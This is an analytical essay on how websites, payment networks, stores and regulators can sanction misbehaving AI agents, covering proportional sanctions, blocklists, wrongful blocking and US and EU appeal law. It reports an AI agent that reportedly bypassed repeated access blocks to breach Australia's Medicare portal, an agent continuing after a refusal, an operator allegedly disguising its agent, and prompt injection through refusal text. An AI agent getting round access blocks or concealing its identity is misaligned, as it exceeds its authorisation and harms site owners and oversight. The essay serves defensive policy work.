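Both accounts could be true. A network can write a broad rule and leave banks to guess what it covers. Banks have good reason to interpret it strictly, because being too lenient risks a fine, while being too strict loses them only a little business. They already had cause to treat adult content as risky, because Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) require them to register online merchants who sell it. The store has even more to lose, because it could be added to MATCH. The rule that the processors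 cited is in Chapter 5 of Mastercard's main rulebook, and Paystand's list of reasons for adding a merchant to MATCH includes violating that chapter's standards.

The pressure led itch.io to hide its free adult games along with the paid ones. It began to restore the free ones about a week later.

A vague rule against "harmful agents" would probably have a similar effect. Perplexity's bank can't judge whether Comet may shop on Amazon, so it might drop Perplexity as a customer to be safe. A limit on the share of an operator's purchases that end in disputes would leave the bank much less to guess about, but it would cover only agents that buy things.

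## Choosing a sanction and judging whether it works

An agent can be sanctioned only if some gatekeeper is in a position to act. That gatekeeper usually has gentler options than cutting the agent off completely. The choice depends mostly on how sure the gatekeeper is that the agent misbehaved and how many innocent people the sanction would affect.

### Which gatekeeper can act on which harm

In the table, S means the gatekeeper can see the misconduct, T means it can act in time to limit the harm, and R means it can reach the party responsible. Brackets mean "only in some cases", and a dash means none of the three applies.

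| Misconduct | Site or its reverse proxy | Operator of a hosted agent | Payment network | Search engine | App or extension store | Browser maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | (S) (T) (R) | S (T) R | (R) | (R) | (R) | – |
| Fraud and unwanted purchases | (S) (T) (R) | (S) (T) R | (S) (T) R | (S) (T) (R) | (S) (T) (R) | (S) (T) (R) |
| Ignoring a site's stated rules | (S) (T) (R) | S T R | (R) | (R) | (R) | – |
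| Overload | S T (R) | S T R | (R) | (R) | (R) | – |
| Publishing harmful or false material | S (T) (R) | (S) (T) R | (R) | (S) (T) (R) | (R) | – |
| Concealing identity | (S) (T) (R) | S T R | (R) | (R) | (R) | – |

These marks are judgements, and some are generous. Those in the operator's column apply only if the operator wants to stop the misconduct, which is doubtful for concealment because the operator often does the concealing. The browser maker's column leaves out agents the browser maker built, since it is their operator.

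Many cells for payment networks, search engines and stores contain only a bracketed R. These companies could hurt an operator that sells subscriptions, wants visitors from search or distributes an app, but they'd have to learn of the misconduct from someone else. They can detect fraud themselves, because a fake shop has to attract customers and a thief has to make a payment to use a stolen card.

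For the other harms, the site and the operator have to do most of the enforcement. The site notices the damage and the operator can find the user behind it, so getting complaints from the site to the operator quickly may help more than any new penalty. If the agent runs on someone's own computer with no operator, the site has to deal with the harm almost alone.

### The order of sanctions

Pattison and colleagues propose a principle of proportional restriction, under which a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available. This is a good starting point, but finding the least restrictive means takes work, and a small site may have no one to do it. The principle also needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a restriction.

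Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a probability *p* that a visitor is harmful. A sanction would prevent harm worth *H* if the gatekeeper is right and cost a harmless visitor *C* if it is wrong. The sanction does more good than damage when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If a harmful session does $50 of damage and asking for confirmation costs a harmless user perhaps 10 cents' worth of time, asking makes sense whenever *p* is above 0.2 per cent. Closing an account might cost a harmless user $100, so it makes sense only when *p* is above 67 per cent. The detector in the earlier illustration, whose flags were right 9 per cent of the time, is easily accurate enough to justify asking for confirmation, but not nearly accurate enough to justify closing accounts.

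From mildest to most severe, the sanctions run as follows.

**A warning** needs only one credible complaint, because a mistaken one wastes only a few minutes. It should go to the user or to a person at the operator rather than to the agent, since the agent that took the hospital data carried on after a refusal.

An automatic flag is enough to justify **an extra check**. The check should require something the agent can't supply by itself, such as the user's confirmation on another device.

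A site can justify **slower service** by measuring the load a program puts on its server. It can reply with the code 429, which means "Too Many Requests", and a well-behaved program then waits before trying again. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, 2026) introduced a system that keeps checking whether bots on Cloudflare's verified list respect these replies and robots.txt. If a program keeps sending requests without waiting after a 429, the site has fairly clear evidence for a stronger sanction.

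Slowing an agent down does little to stop a thief who needs only one request. It also works less well on software than on people. Cloudflare's paper on agents, in a passage Rijo quotes, says agents "put up with friction no person would".

Before **blocking one user**, a site should have records that connect the misconduct to that account. It should also rule out the most likely explanations that would clear the user, which for agents include a stolen password and a malicious add-on. If the site has accounts, tools such as Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs let it block one user without affecting the agent's other users.

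Before blocking an operator, a site needs evidence about the operator itself, such as the same misconduct across many unrelated users, a record of ignored complaints, or a controlled test like the one Cloudflare ran on Perplexity. Even strong evidence against a few users doesn't justify blocking the whole operator.

**Loss of payment or listing** affects the operator everywhere, including on sites that never had a problem with it. Someone other than the complaining site should therefore check the evidence, and the operator should have a chance to answer it. Google's treatment of Entrust is a reasonable model, because Google published its grounds and relied on a record of several incidents.

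A gatekeeper doesn't always have to start with the mildest sanction. If an intrusion could do $5,000 of damage, the formula supports a block that costs $100 once *p* passes about 2 per cent. Even then, a short block is better than a long one, because an hour's exclusion costs a harmless user much less than a permanent ban and gives the site time to check its logs. Gatekeepers should also be suspicious of their own estimates of *C*, since somebody else usually pays that cost.

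Intermediate sanctions are also possible. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can block some agents only on pages that carry advertising. A shop could let an agent read product pages but not place orders.

Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* also describes work on replacing the split between bad bots and good humans with continuous trust ratings. A rating suits the milder sanctions because it works like an estimate of *p* that rises and falls with behaviour. It is a poor basis for a ban unless the operator can find out what lowered it.

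### The cost of blocking an operator

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 users and 50 of them use its agent to abuse websites. If every site blocks the operator, the block stops those 50 people and shuts out 999,950 others:

999,950 ÷ 50 = 19,999 harmless users for each abuser

If losing the agent costs each harmless user 50 cents, the block costs those users about $10,000 in total for every abuser it stops. It is worthwhile only if the average abuser would have done more harm than that.

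Blocking individual users does far better, even if the sites do it badly. If they block 40 of the 50 abusers and 100 harmless people, they shut out 2.5 harmless people for each abuser. Blocking the whole operator to catch the last 10 abusers would then shut out another 999,850 harmless people, or 99,985 for each extra abuser.

The ratio of harmless users to abusers can be quite different at a single site. Imagine a small ticket shop that gets 200 of the operator's users in a month, including all 50 abusers. Blocking the operator would turn away 150 harmless customers, or three for each abuser. A shop that can't tell its visitors apart might reasonably accept that. But it would be a mistake for thousands of other sites to copy the shop's decision, because nearly all their visitors from the same operator are harmless.

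An operator-wide block is still right in some cases, most clearly when the agent itself is faulty. If an update makes the agent retry a failed order every second, all 1,000,000 users are running the same faulty software, so it makes no sense to look for the 50 bad users. The site should block the agent until a test shows that the operator has fixed the fault.

Another case is an operator that deliberately gets round refusals. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified list because of Perplexity's own alleged conduct, so the honesty of Perplexity's users was irrelevant. The same applies to an operator that receives evidence about 50 abusers among its million users and does nothing for a month. A sanction still hurts the other 999,950, but they can move to a competitor, and the threat of losing them gives the operator a reason to deal with the 50.

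During an attack, a site may also have to block an operator for a few hours because it can't yet separate the attacker from everyone else.

### The Medicare breach, gatekeeper by gatekeeper

OpenAI had by far the best chance of stopping the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, because it could have ended the run at any time. The agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks before it reached the non-public areas, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. A program that paused any agent after several blocks might have prevented the breach, even with no other information about the task.

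The review that eventually found the breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reported. Nobody could have reviewed that many by hand. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for how the company handled its response.

The agent tried and failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Medicare. The institute could have recorded the failed attempts, blocked the source and warned other agencies. But the agent moved on before dawn, so a warning sent during office hours would have come too late. A shared list of suspect sources that updated automatically might have helped, provided the agent kept the same network address or signed its requests.

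Services Australia, or the operator of its reverse proxy if it used one, could have seen the agent sending instructions to the server. Fixing the vulnerability or filtering out suspicious instructions could have prevented the entry, whether by a person or an agent. An alert about new files on the server would have come too late to prevent it, but could have shortened the 83 days before anyone told the agency.

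The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) described the portal as holding non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending. That may be why nobody was watching it more closely.

The other gatekeepers could have done very little that morning. The network carrying the traffic would have seen ordinary encrypted requests to a government website. If the agent used a browser, the browser would have found the portal's address safe. A search engine might have seen a query about Medicare spending. There was no purchase for a bank to decline, and an internal agent doesn't appear in an app store.

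OpenAI's security team knew about the breach by 12 August, but nobody outside the company could punish it until they knew too. Services Australia could have blocked OpenAI's agents from 11 September, when its staff first saw the email. A block would have turned away people using ChatGPT to look up public information, who had no connection with the internal agent. It would also have left the vulnerability open to everyone else.

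Other gatekeepers could have acted from 24 September, when the prime minister made the breach public. An app store could have refused updates to ChatGPT until OpenAI promised to report incidents faster, much as Apple put pressure on xAI. But no store has a rule about how quickly a developer must disclose a test that went wrong. Governments and courts seem better suited to handle this. On 16 November, for example, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a test of how much protection an AI company has to provide.

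### Cheap identities

Any sanction is weaker if the offender can return under a new name. The standard analysis is *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001). In their model, many players repeatedly meet at random. In each meeting a player can cooperate or cheat, and cheating brings a larger immediate gain. Everyone can see the record attached to a player's name, but a player can switch to a new name for free.

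If names were permanent, people could refuse to cooperate with known cheats, and that threat would keep most players honest. But a cheat who can change names freely can discard a bad record and look just like an innocent newcomer, so cheating and starting again is a good strategy if the others treat newcomers well.

The model's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a good record. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, so keeping a good name is worth more than the gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. The social cost in the paper's title is the poor treatment of honest newcomers.

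A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the dues have to be. Suppose each abusive purchase earns an agent's user $2 and the shop catches one in ten, closing the account each time. An account then earns $20 on average before it closes:

$2 ÷ 0.1 = $20

Closing accounts deters this user only if a new account costs more than $20, counting the time spent waiting for full access. A shop that catches only one purchase in twenty has to make a new account cost more than $40. Better detection and more expensive accounts can therefore partly substitute for each other.

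Agents may be making new identities easier to get. Computerworld (2026) reported that Cloudflare now lets agents open an account with it, start a paid subscription and register a domain. A person has to accept the terms of service first but can leave the rest to the agent. Each account still has a person and a means of payment behind it, so a company can impose a meaningful penalty by refusing to deal with the same person twice.

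Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives to dues. An entry fee lets sites trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining. The other alternative is a free pseudonym that each person gets once for a particular community and cannot replace. They described a way to issue these pseudonyms with encryption, without revealing who holds which one. A ticket site could then ban someone for good without learning who they were. However, some organisation has to make sure nobody gets two.

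Local agents avoid some sanctions without changing names, although closing the customer's account still works. Strict rules for hosted agents could push more people towards local ones, which would leave sites with less information.

If the agent runs on an open-weight model, enforcers can't rely on the developer either and have to look for something else the wrongdoer needs, such as rented computers or a payment account. Rented computers may not always be necessary, though. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic report on the possibility that AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

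### McColo and the return of spam

Offenders can also move to a company that scrutinizes its customers less. The best-known example is McColo, a California web host whose customers used its servers to control botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. In November 2008 the Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November.

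Spam fell immediately after the two companies' decision, by between half and three-quarters according to most estimates at the time. But the hijacked computers and the people who had controlled them were still there, and over the following months the spammers found other hosts and rebuilt their networks. Google's email security service, Postini, reported that spam was back to roughly its old level by the second half of March 2009.

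Someone who measured the shutdown after a week would have called it a triumph, and someone who measured it after five months might have called it a failure. Both would be missing something. Suppose spam fell by two-thirds and then climbed back steadily over four and a half months. The average reduction over that time would be one-third, which adds up to a month and a half's worth of spam that nobody received:

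4.5 months × ⅓ = 1.5 months

The actual recovery was less steady than that, but the benefit was large for a sanction that required so little. The benefit was temporary because spammers could replace McColo. The banks that processed payments from spammers' customers were harder to replace, which is why complaints to card networks seem to have done more lasting damage in some trades.

Gatekeepers that punish agents should expect something similar. If network providers disconnect a host that tolerates abusive agents, the attacks may drop sharply for a while and then return from elsewhere. The quiet period would be a good time to fix the weaknesses that the agents were exploiting.

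The number of bans is a poor measure of whether sanctions work. A shop that closes 1,000 accounts may have banned the same abuser many times. Better measures are the remaining losses and the time an offender takes to return. Both should be measured across several sites, since a ban at one shop may only move the problem to another. A comparison group also helps. McCoy and colleagues could see the effect of complaints partly because they also followed sellers' accounts that nobody had complained about.

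### Shared blocklists

If sites shared a list of harmful agents, an agent banned from one site couldn't simply start again at the next. No widely used public list seems to exist yet. The closest equivalents are Cloudflare's BotBase directory of bots and the blocking rules the company writes for its customers.

Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a feature, Bot Preference Sync, that makes the directory more powerful. A site owner chooses which categories of bot to refuse, such as those that collect text for training, and Cloudflare writes the names of those bots into the site's robots.txt and updates them periodically from BotBase. Any instructions already in the file stay there, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. The feature saves owners a lot of work, but they may be refusing bots they have never heard of.

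Blycha and colleagues propose a stricter system, an independent legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and revoking a registration would end the agent's authority to act. They leave open how the registry would be governed and how the whole design would be tested. Those are large gaps, because a single registry that can shut off an agent everywhere would have more power than any other gatekeeper.

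Email has had shared blocklists for much longer. Spamhaus, a non-profit founded by Steve Linford in 1998, publishes lists of addresses associated with spam. The receiving mail server looks up the sender's address and decides what to do with the message. Spamhaus does not block email itself, but so many mail providers use its lists that a listing can stop a company's email from reaching much of the world.

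Spamhaus keeps one list of known spam sources that its researchers have investigated and another of hijacked computers, whose owners may not know about the problem. A list of agents should make the same distinction, since an operator that deceives websites deserves different treatment from one whose agents have been hijacked.

Blocklist operators also face lawsuits and attacks. The marketing company e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in the United States in 2006 over a listing. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, stopped defending the case because it didn't accept the court's authority, and the judge awarded e360 about $11.7 million. Years of appeals reduced the award to $3. In 2013 attackers flooded Spamhaus with traffic in one of the largest such attacks up to then. Anyone who runs a list of harmful agents will need lawyers and servers that can withstand such attacks, as well as good evidence.

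Spamhaus has also used listings as pressure. In 2007 it listed addresses belonging to nic.at, the registry for Austrian domain names, after the registry declined to delete domains that Spamhaus linked to phishing. The registry said Austrian law didn't let it delete them. The listing was equivalent to an operator-wide block, even though the registry had sent no spam itself.

A mistake on a shared list reaches every subscriber. In July 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's verified bots feature affected certain Google bots for about 20 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025). Cloudflare warned that customers might see more of their traffic classed as automated. A site with strict rules could have turned away Google's crawler during the fault without changing its settings.

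A wrong entry is harder to correct than a fault like this because other lists may copy it. Suppose a list wrongly names a shopping agent and removes it an hour later, but a second list copies the entry during that hour. If the second list updates once a week and the sites that use it refresh their copies once a day, some shops could turn the agent away for about eight days after the first list corrected its mistake. While the agent is on both lists, anyone who checks may also mistake the second entry for independent confirmation.

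Each entry should therefore state where it came from, what the evidence was and when it expires. Expiry is especially useful because it removes mistakes that nobody has noticed. It also lets some offenders back in, but an offender who can get a new name for a few dollars would probably do that rather than wait.

That weakness is a good reason to prefer lists of agents in good standing for sensitive actions, such as large purchases. An offender can escape a blocklist by changing names, but the new name won't be on the approved list. The drawback, which Friedman and Resnick described, is that honest newcomers aren't on it either. Agent Community's objection to Cloudflare's traffic requirements is about this burden on newcomers. A fairer list would let a new operator qualify through a period of small, low-risk transactions, however little traffic it has.

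## Wrongful blocking, notice and appeal

In October 2025 Google Safe Browsing flagged every website under immich.cloud as dangerous. The domain belonged to the team behind Immich, a free program that people run on their own servers to store photos. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the team's account.

The trouble started with preview sites, temporary copies of Immich that its developers can have put online, each at its own address, to try out a proposed change. Google listed the addresses of several copies and their login pages in its Search Console, and said that they "attempt to trick users into doing something dangerous". It didn't say what made them look deceptive. Rasmussen guessed that Google had taken them for imitations of Immich's own demo site.

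Google put the warning on the whole domain, including the team's internal tools, because of a few flagged pages. After a few days the team realised that the warning wouldn't go away by itself and that they would have to open a Google account and use Search Console to ask for a review. They wrote that the pages were copies they had made of their own product, and Google cleared the domain a day or two later. Google flagged the domain again as soon as they created another preview site.

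The appeal corrected the listing but left its cause in place. The team planned to move its previews to a separate domain. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* adds that the team had to move away from its .cloud addresses, and that Jellyfin, YunoHost and Nextcloud, which people also run on their own servers, have had similar problems.

*My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing* (Brennan, 2022) describes a very similar case involving a small server for the social network Mastodon. Brennan suspected that his login page looked too much like those of better-known Mastodon servers. Honest copies of a program look like each other and like phishing copies. Agents could easily run into the same problem, since thousands of people run OpenClaw and a site that has detected one abusive copy may treat the others as abusive too.

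Google accepts that it may sometimes misidentify a safe site, and it answers requests for review. Apple may be harder to reach. *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning on two of my legitimate sites*, a site owner's complaint from 2026, reports that Safari was still flagging two sites that Google's list showed as clean, and that Apple had not replied after a week. *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning persists after hosting migration* describes two requests sent to Apple in July and August 2026, neither of which was acknowledged. Nobody has confirmed either account, and Apple may have been right to flag the sites, but owners can't find out if Apple doesn't reply.

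Mistakes can harm automated visitors too. In July 2025, a fault at Cloudflare affected some of Google's bots for about 20 hours.

### Suing in the United States

American law gives a wrongly blocked party very little recourse. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, after a New York court had held an online service responsible for its users' posts because the service screened some of them. That ruling gave companies a reason not to filter anything.

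Section 230(c)(2) protects filtering in two ways. Part (A) covers a company that acts "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Part (B) covers a company that gives others the technical means to restrict access to such material, and it doesn't mention good faith. A browser's blocklist seems to fit part (B) fairly well.

The leading case on part (B) is the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people videos and games if they agreed to see adverts while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classed Zango's programs as adware and blocked them, and Zango said that customers couldn't override the block. The judges held that Kaspersky was immune even if that were true, noting that a customer who disliked the software could uninstall it and buy another company's.

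Goldman (2009) concluded in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* that a blacklisted company couldn't use the courts to change its classification and would have to rely on whatever correction process the software maker offered.

One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He imagined a browser that quietly removed search results favourable to its maker's competitors. Users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to switch browsers, and they wouldn't complain to the blocked company the way Zango's customers did.

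Ten years later the same court, the Ninth Circuit, narrowed the immunity in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Both companies sell security software. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag two of Enigma's programs as threats and "potentially unwanted programs". Two of the three judges held that the immunity doesn't cover blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus". The third objected that the statute contains no exception for competitors. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, also thinks *Zango* should have settled the matter.

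Enigma still had to show that Malwarebytes had broken a law. It claimed false advertising, which requires a false statement of fact. In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the majority held that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company uses them about software, because someone can check whether a program is malware. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a statement of fact. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, warning that security companies could now be liable whenever a court disagreed with their classification.

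Under the 2023 ruling, a browser maker takes a much greater legal risk by calling a rival's agent "malicious" than by calling it "potentially unwanted". But the vaguer label is less useful to an operator trying to find out what to fix.

Enigma sued Malwarebytes on 7 October 2016. The trial court dismissed the case twice, and the Ninth Circuit revived it both times. On 6 June 2024, the trial court refused to dismiss Enigma's claims (Tushnet 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). By then, Enigma had spent more than seven and a half years establishing that a court should hear them. Enigma also alleged that an affiliate asked Malwarebytes for an explanation and a reconsideration in 2018 but never got a formal explanation (*Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, Northern District of California).

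A blocked party can also lose even when a court rejects the blocker's claim of immunity. The Republican National Committee sued Google for sending its fundraising emails to Gmail users' spam folders. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026) reports that the lower court rejected Google's Section 230 defence but dismissed the case because the committee hadn't made out a legal claim. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports that the court found Google isn't a "common carrier" like an airline or taxi service under Californian law. Grande's *9th Circ. Upholds Ax Of RNC Suit Over Google Email Filtering* (2026) notes that the committee hadn't shown the kind of user relationship its claims needed.

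An agent's operator would probably have the same difficulty with a reverse proxy, because the proxy's customer is the website and the operator usually has no contract with the proxy.

Section 230(c)(2) is a poor fit for blocking agents, because Congress wrote it for material that people receive. An online shop that blocks an agent restricts access to its own pages, which it presumably doesn't find objectionable. A court could treat the agent's requests as the objectionable material, but that would stretch the statute's wording. The shop may not need the immunity anyway, because the agent's operator would first have to find a law that entitled the agent to access the site.

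### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some blocked parties a right to an explanation and an appeal. Suppose an app store removes a small company's shopping agent. Under Article 17, the store has to send the company a statement of reasons, which software can write. According to *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024), the statement must give the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term the store relied on and why it applies, and how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also give the duration, the countries affected and any use of automated tools.

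Under Article 20 the company then has at least six months to complain to the store, free of charge. The store can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software, and it must reverse its original decision if the complaint shows that decision was wrong. If the company is still unhappy, Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets it take the dispute to any certified outside body. That body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the store, but the company can still go to court.

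A service doesn't have to explain its decision under Article 17 if the content was "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as spam, or if it has no electronic contact details for the person affected. Both exceptions could apply to many agents.

These rights also depend on what kind of company did the blocking. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* applies to hosting services, which store information for their customers. Articles 20 and 21 exempt small firms and apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also show this information to the public. The table gives the likely result for each gatekeeper.

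| Gatekeeper | Statement of reasons | Complaint and outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes, to the app's maker | Yes, unless the store is a small firm |
| Marketplace or social network | Probably, to a user whose account it restricts | Probably, unless it is a small firm |
| Shop selling only its own goods | No | No |
| Search engine | Only if it counts as a hosting service | Only if it counts as an online platform |
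| Reverse proxy | No | No |
| Browser blocklist | Probably not | Probably not |
| Card network | Probably not | Probably not |

The final text of the Act, published by the Council of the EU, gives reverse proxies as an example of "caching" services, which store information briefly to speed up its delivery. Husovec says these services must be open about how they moderate and meet some basic standards of fairness, but don't have to justify individual decisions or hear appeals. This is a large gap for agents, because the service that blocks them is often a reverse proxy.

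The EU's Digital Services Act mentions search engines without assigning them to a category. Microsoft holds that the owners of sites in Bing's index aren't "recipients of the service". If so, they have no rights under Article 17. Husovec notes that a separate EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, let a company see the complaint that led a search engine to delist its site.

The introductory part of the Act doesn't mention browser blocklists. Google doesn't carry or store a site's pages when it adds the address to a blocklist, so the Act probably doesn't cover that decision. If so, the Immich team had no right to reasons or an appeal when Safe Browsing put a warning on their whole domain, though they would have had a right to reasons and two kinds of appeal if Google had removed one of their apps from Google Play.

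Even where the Act applies, it mostly protects account holders. If a marketplace suspends a shopper for using an agent, the shopper may be entitled to an explanation, but the agent's operator, who could change the agent, probably isn't.

### Blocks that nobody notices

The Immich team found out about the warning because it filled the screen, but when a site blocks an agent, the agent may just go to another site. If a user asks for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon and one booking site blocks the agent, the agent can recommend the cheapest room it found on the others. The user doesn't know to complain, and the booking site's operators may take the lack of complaints as proof that their filter is accurate.

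Slowing an agent down is even harder to notice. Suppose a booking site's pages normally load in half a second, so an agent can read 40 hotel pages in 20 seconds. If the site secretly adds 15 seconds to each page, the same job takes more than ten minutes. An agent that gives up after two minutes will have read only seven pages. Its user gets a recommendation based on seven hotels instead of 40, and the site just seems slow.

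Judge Fisher's worry about covert blocking is more serious here, because a person using a browser might at least notice that a page is missing. Covert sanctions are already used elsewhere. Google lists "hide search results silently" among its responses to harmful content on a help page. Husovec counts reduced speed and shadow banning (hiding someone's posts without telling them) among the restrictions that a hosting service has to explain. But a reverse proxy that reduced speed would not have to explain it.

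Operators have a better chance than users of detecting that a site is slowing their agents, because an operator with thousands of users can compare the site's response times for agents and for an ordinary browser. A steady gap would be suspicious, but the operator still couldn't tell whether the site was slowing agents on purpose or had put them on a cheaper, slower server. A site that slows agents deliberately should disclose it by replying with the 429 code and the standard Retry-After header, which gives the waiting time.

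### A workable procedure

Notice to an agent has to start with something the agent can read. When a site refuses a request, it could return a short set of standard codes as well as the usual error page. A ticket site might send this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Restriction | No new orders; browsing still allowed |
| Applies to | This account only |
| Reason | Purchase limit exceeded |
| Decided by | Automated system |
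| Ends | 18:00 tomorrow, unless renewed |
| Appeal | A web address and a case number |

Fixed codes are safer than free text in refusals because an agent trained to obey written instructions in a refusal would be an easy target for prompt injection. A code such as "purchase limit exceeded" contains no instructions for the agent to follow.

The agent should pass the notice on to its user, but a site can't count on that. If the user has an account, the site can email them directly. If the operator signs its agents' requests and publishes an address for complaints, the site can also contact the operator. The operator needs only the case number and the reason, not what the user was trying to buy. If a local agent doesn't sign its requests and hasn't logged in, the site has no address to write to, so the refusal is the only notice the user can get.

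The site should also keep the requests, any signatures and the signals that triggered the block until the time for an appeal has passed. Without this evidence, a reviewer can only guess whether the decision was right. These records can reveal a lot about a customer, so the site should delete them afterwards.

How quickly someone should review a block depends on how much damage a mistaken one does. Suppose one in ten blocks is a mistake and a review takes three days. Blocking a single account costs an innocent customer $2 a day. Blocking an operator with a million users costs them 5 cents a day each, or $50,000 in total. The expected cost of waiting for the review is then:

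Account: 0.1 × $2 × 3 = $0.60

Operator: 0.1 × $50,000 × 3 = $15,000

A three-day review is reasonable for the account but far too slow for the operator. Some harms happen too quickly for any review to prevent them. If a concert sells out in an hour, an apology the next morning doesn't get the user a ticket, so the site should let users show they are legitimate on the spot, for instance by confirming the order on their phone.

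Most wrongly blocked people won't appeal, so a site's own blocks should expire unless the site has a reason to renew them, just as entries on a shared blocklist should. Suppose a site wrongly blocks 1,000 accounts a month, and 50 of the owners appeal and quickly win. If blocks are permanent, the other 950 accounts stay blocked each month, which adds up to 11,400 after a year. If each block ends after seven days, only about 220 innocent accounts are blocked at any time. Guilty accounts also come back after a week, but the site can block them for longer if they misbehave again.

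A successful appeal should also prevent the same mistake from recurring. Google could have recorded that Immich's preview sites belonged to Immich and checked that record before flagging another one.

Appeals can also be abused, because an agent can write a thousand of them as easily as one. The Digital Services Act addresses a similar problem by requiring platforms to warn people who often submit baseless complaints, then suspend processing of their complaints if they continue. A small shop couldn't run any of this alone, but its reverse proxy could do most of the work, since it already receives the requests and makes many of the decisions.

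Gatekeepers should also publish their error rates, measured by picking blocks at random and having people check them. If reviewers check 500 blocks and find that 40 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 8 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 6 and 10 per cent. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor substitute because it leaves out everyone who never appealed. The Act's final text says that companies using automated tools should limit errors as far as possible, but outsiders can't judge whether a company has done so without a published error rate of this kind.

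### Whether notice helps offenders

If a site explains its blocks to innocent users, guilty users get the explanations too. A ticket tout who is told that an account was blocked for placing 12 orders in ten minutes will place 11 next time. Agents make this much worse, because they could try hundreds of variations overnight and use each notice to improve the next attempt. Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive bulk content, so companies don't have to give spammers this help.

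Offenders learn a good deal without notices. A ticket tout checks whether the agent's orders went through and will soon notice if they didn't, even if the site only slows the agent down. An ordinary user with one failed purchase has nothing to compare it with. Withholding notices therefore confuses innocent people more than professionals, although it probably delays some offenders.

The risk also depends on what the site reveals. If a notice tells a tout that the limit is four tickets per customer, and the tout then buys only four, the tout is now following the rule. If the site caught the tout through an unusual browser fingerprint, revealing that would only help the tout hide. A site can safely publish its rules and name the one that an account broke, while keeping its detection methods secret.

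During an attack, even naming the rule that triggered a block may reveal too much to the attackers. A site where people are trying thousands of stolen card numbers could reasonably hold back its notices for a day or two, as long as it sends them afterwards.

Secret detection methods put innocent users at a disadvantage, because they can't rebut a signal they don't know about. The person reviewing the appeal therefore needs to see the signal and have the power to overrule it. If the block covers a whole operator, the reviewer should come from outside the company that imposed it.

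## Gatekeepers' own interests and government pressure

An outside reviewer matters most when the company that blocked an agent also competes with the agent's operator. Google runs the leading search engine and browser, as well as the blocklist behind most browser warnings, and it has its own agent, Gemini. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents while offering its own, Alexa and Buy For Me. Cloudflare warns websites about agents and sells the tools for filtering them.

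A company can profit from a decision that is also right. Amazon had a commercial reason to keep Comet out of its store, but it also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent, which any shop might object to. A profit motive is less useful as evidence than how a gatekeeper acts when its interests conflict with its published rules, or how companies without the same interest act in similar cases.

### Google's record

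The clearest finding against Google concerns ranking rather than punishment. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission decided on 23 July that Google Search breaks the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law with extra rules for the largest platforms, by ranking its parent company's own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than competing ones. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at €460 million and dates the breach to March 2024. A penalty over Google Play brought the total to €890 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). Google changed its European results in September and warned that this made them worse, but every figure behind the warning came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*).

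The July decision doesn't show that Google has used a spam penalty against a competitor. But an operator whose site fell in the rankings after complaints about its agent could reasonably ask whether Google would have demoted Gemini's pages for the same conduct.

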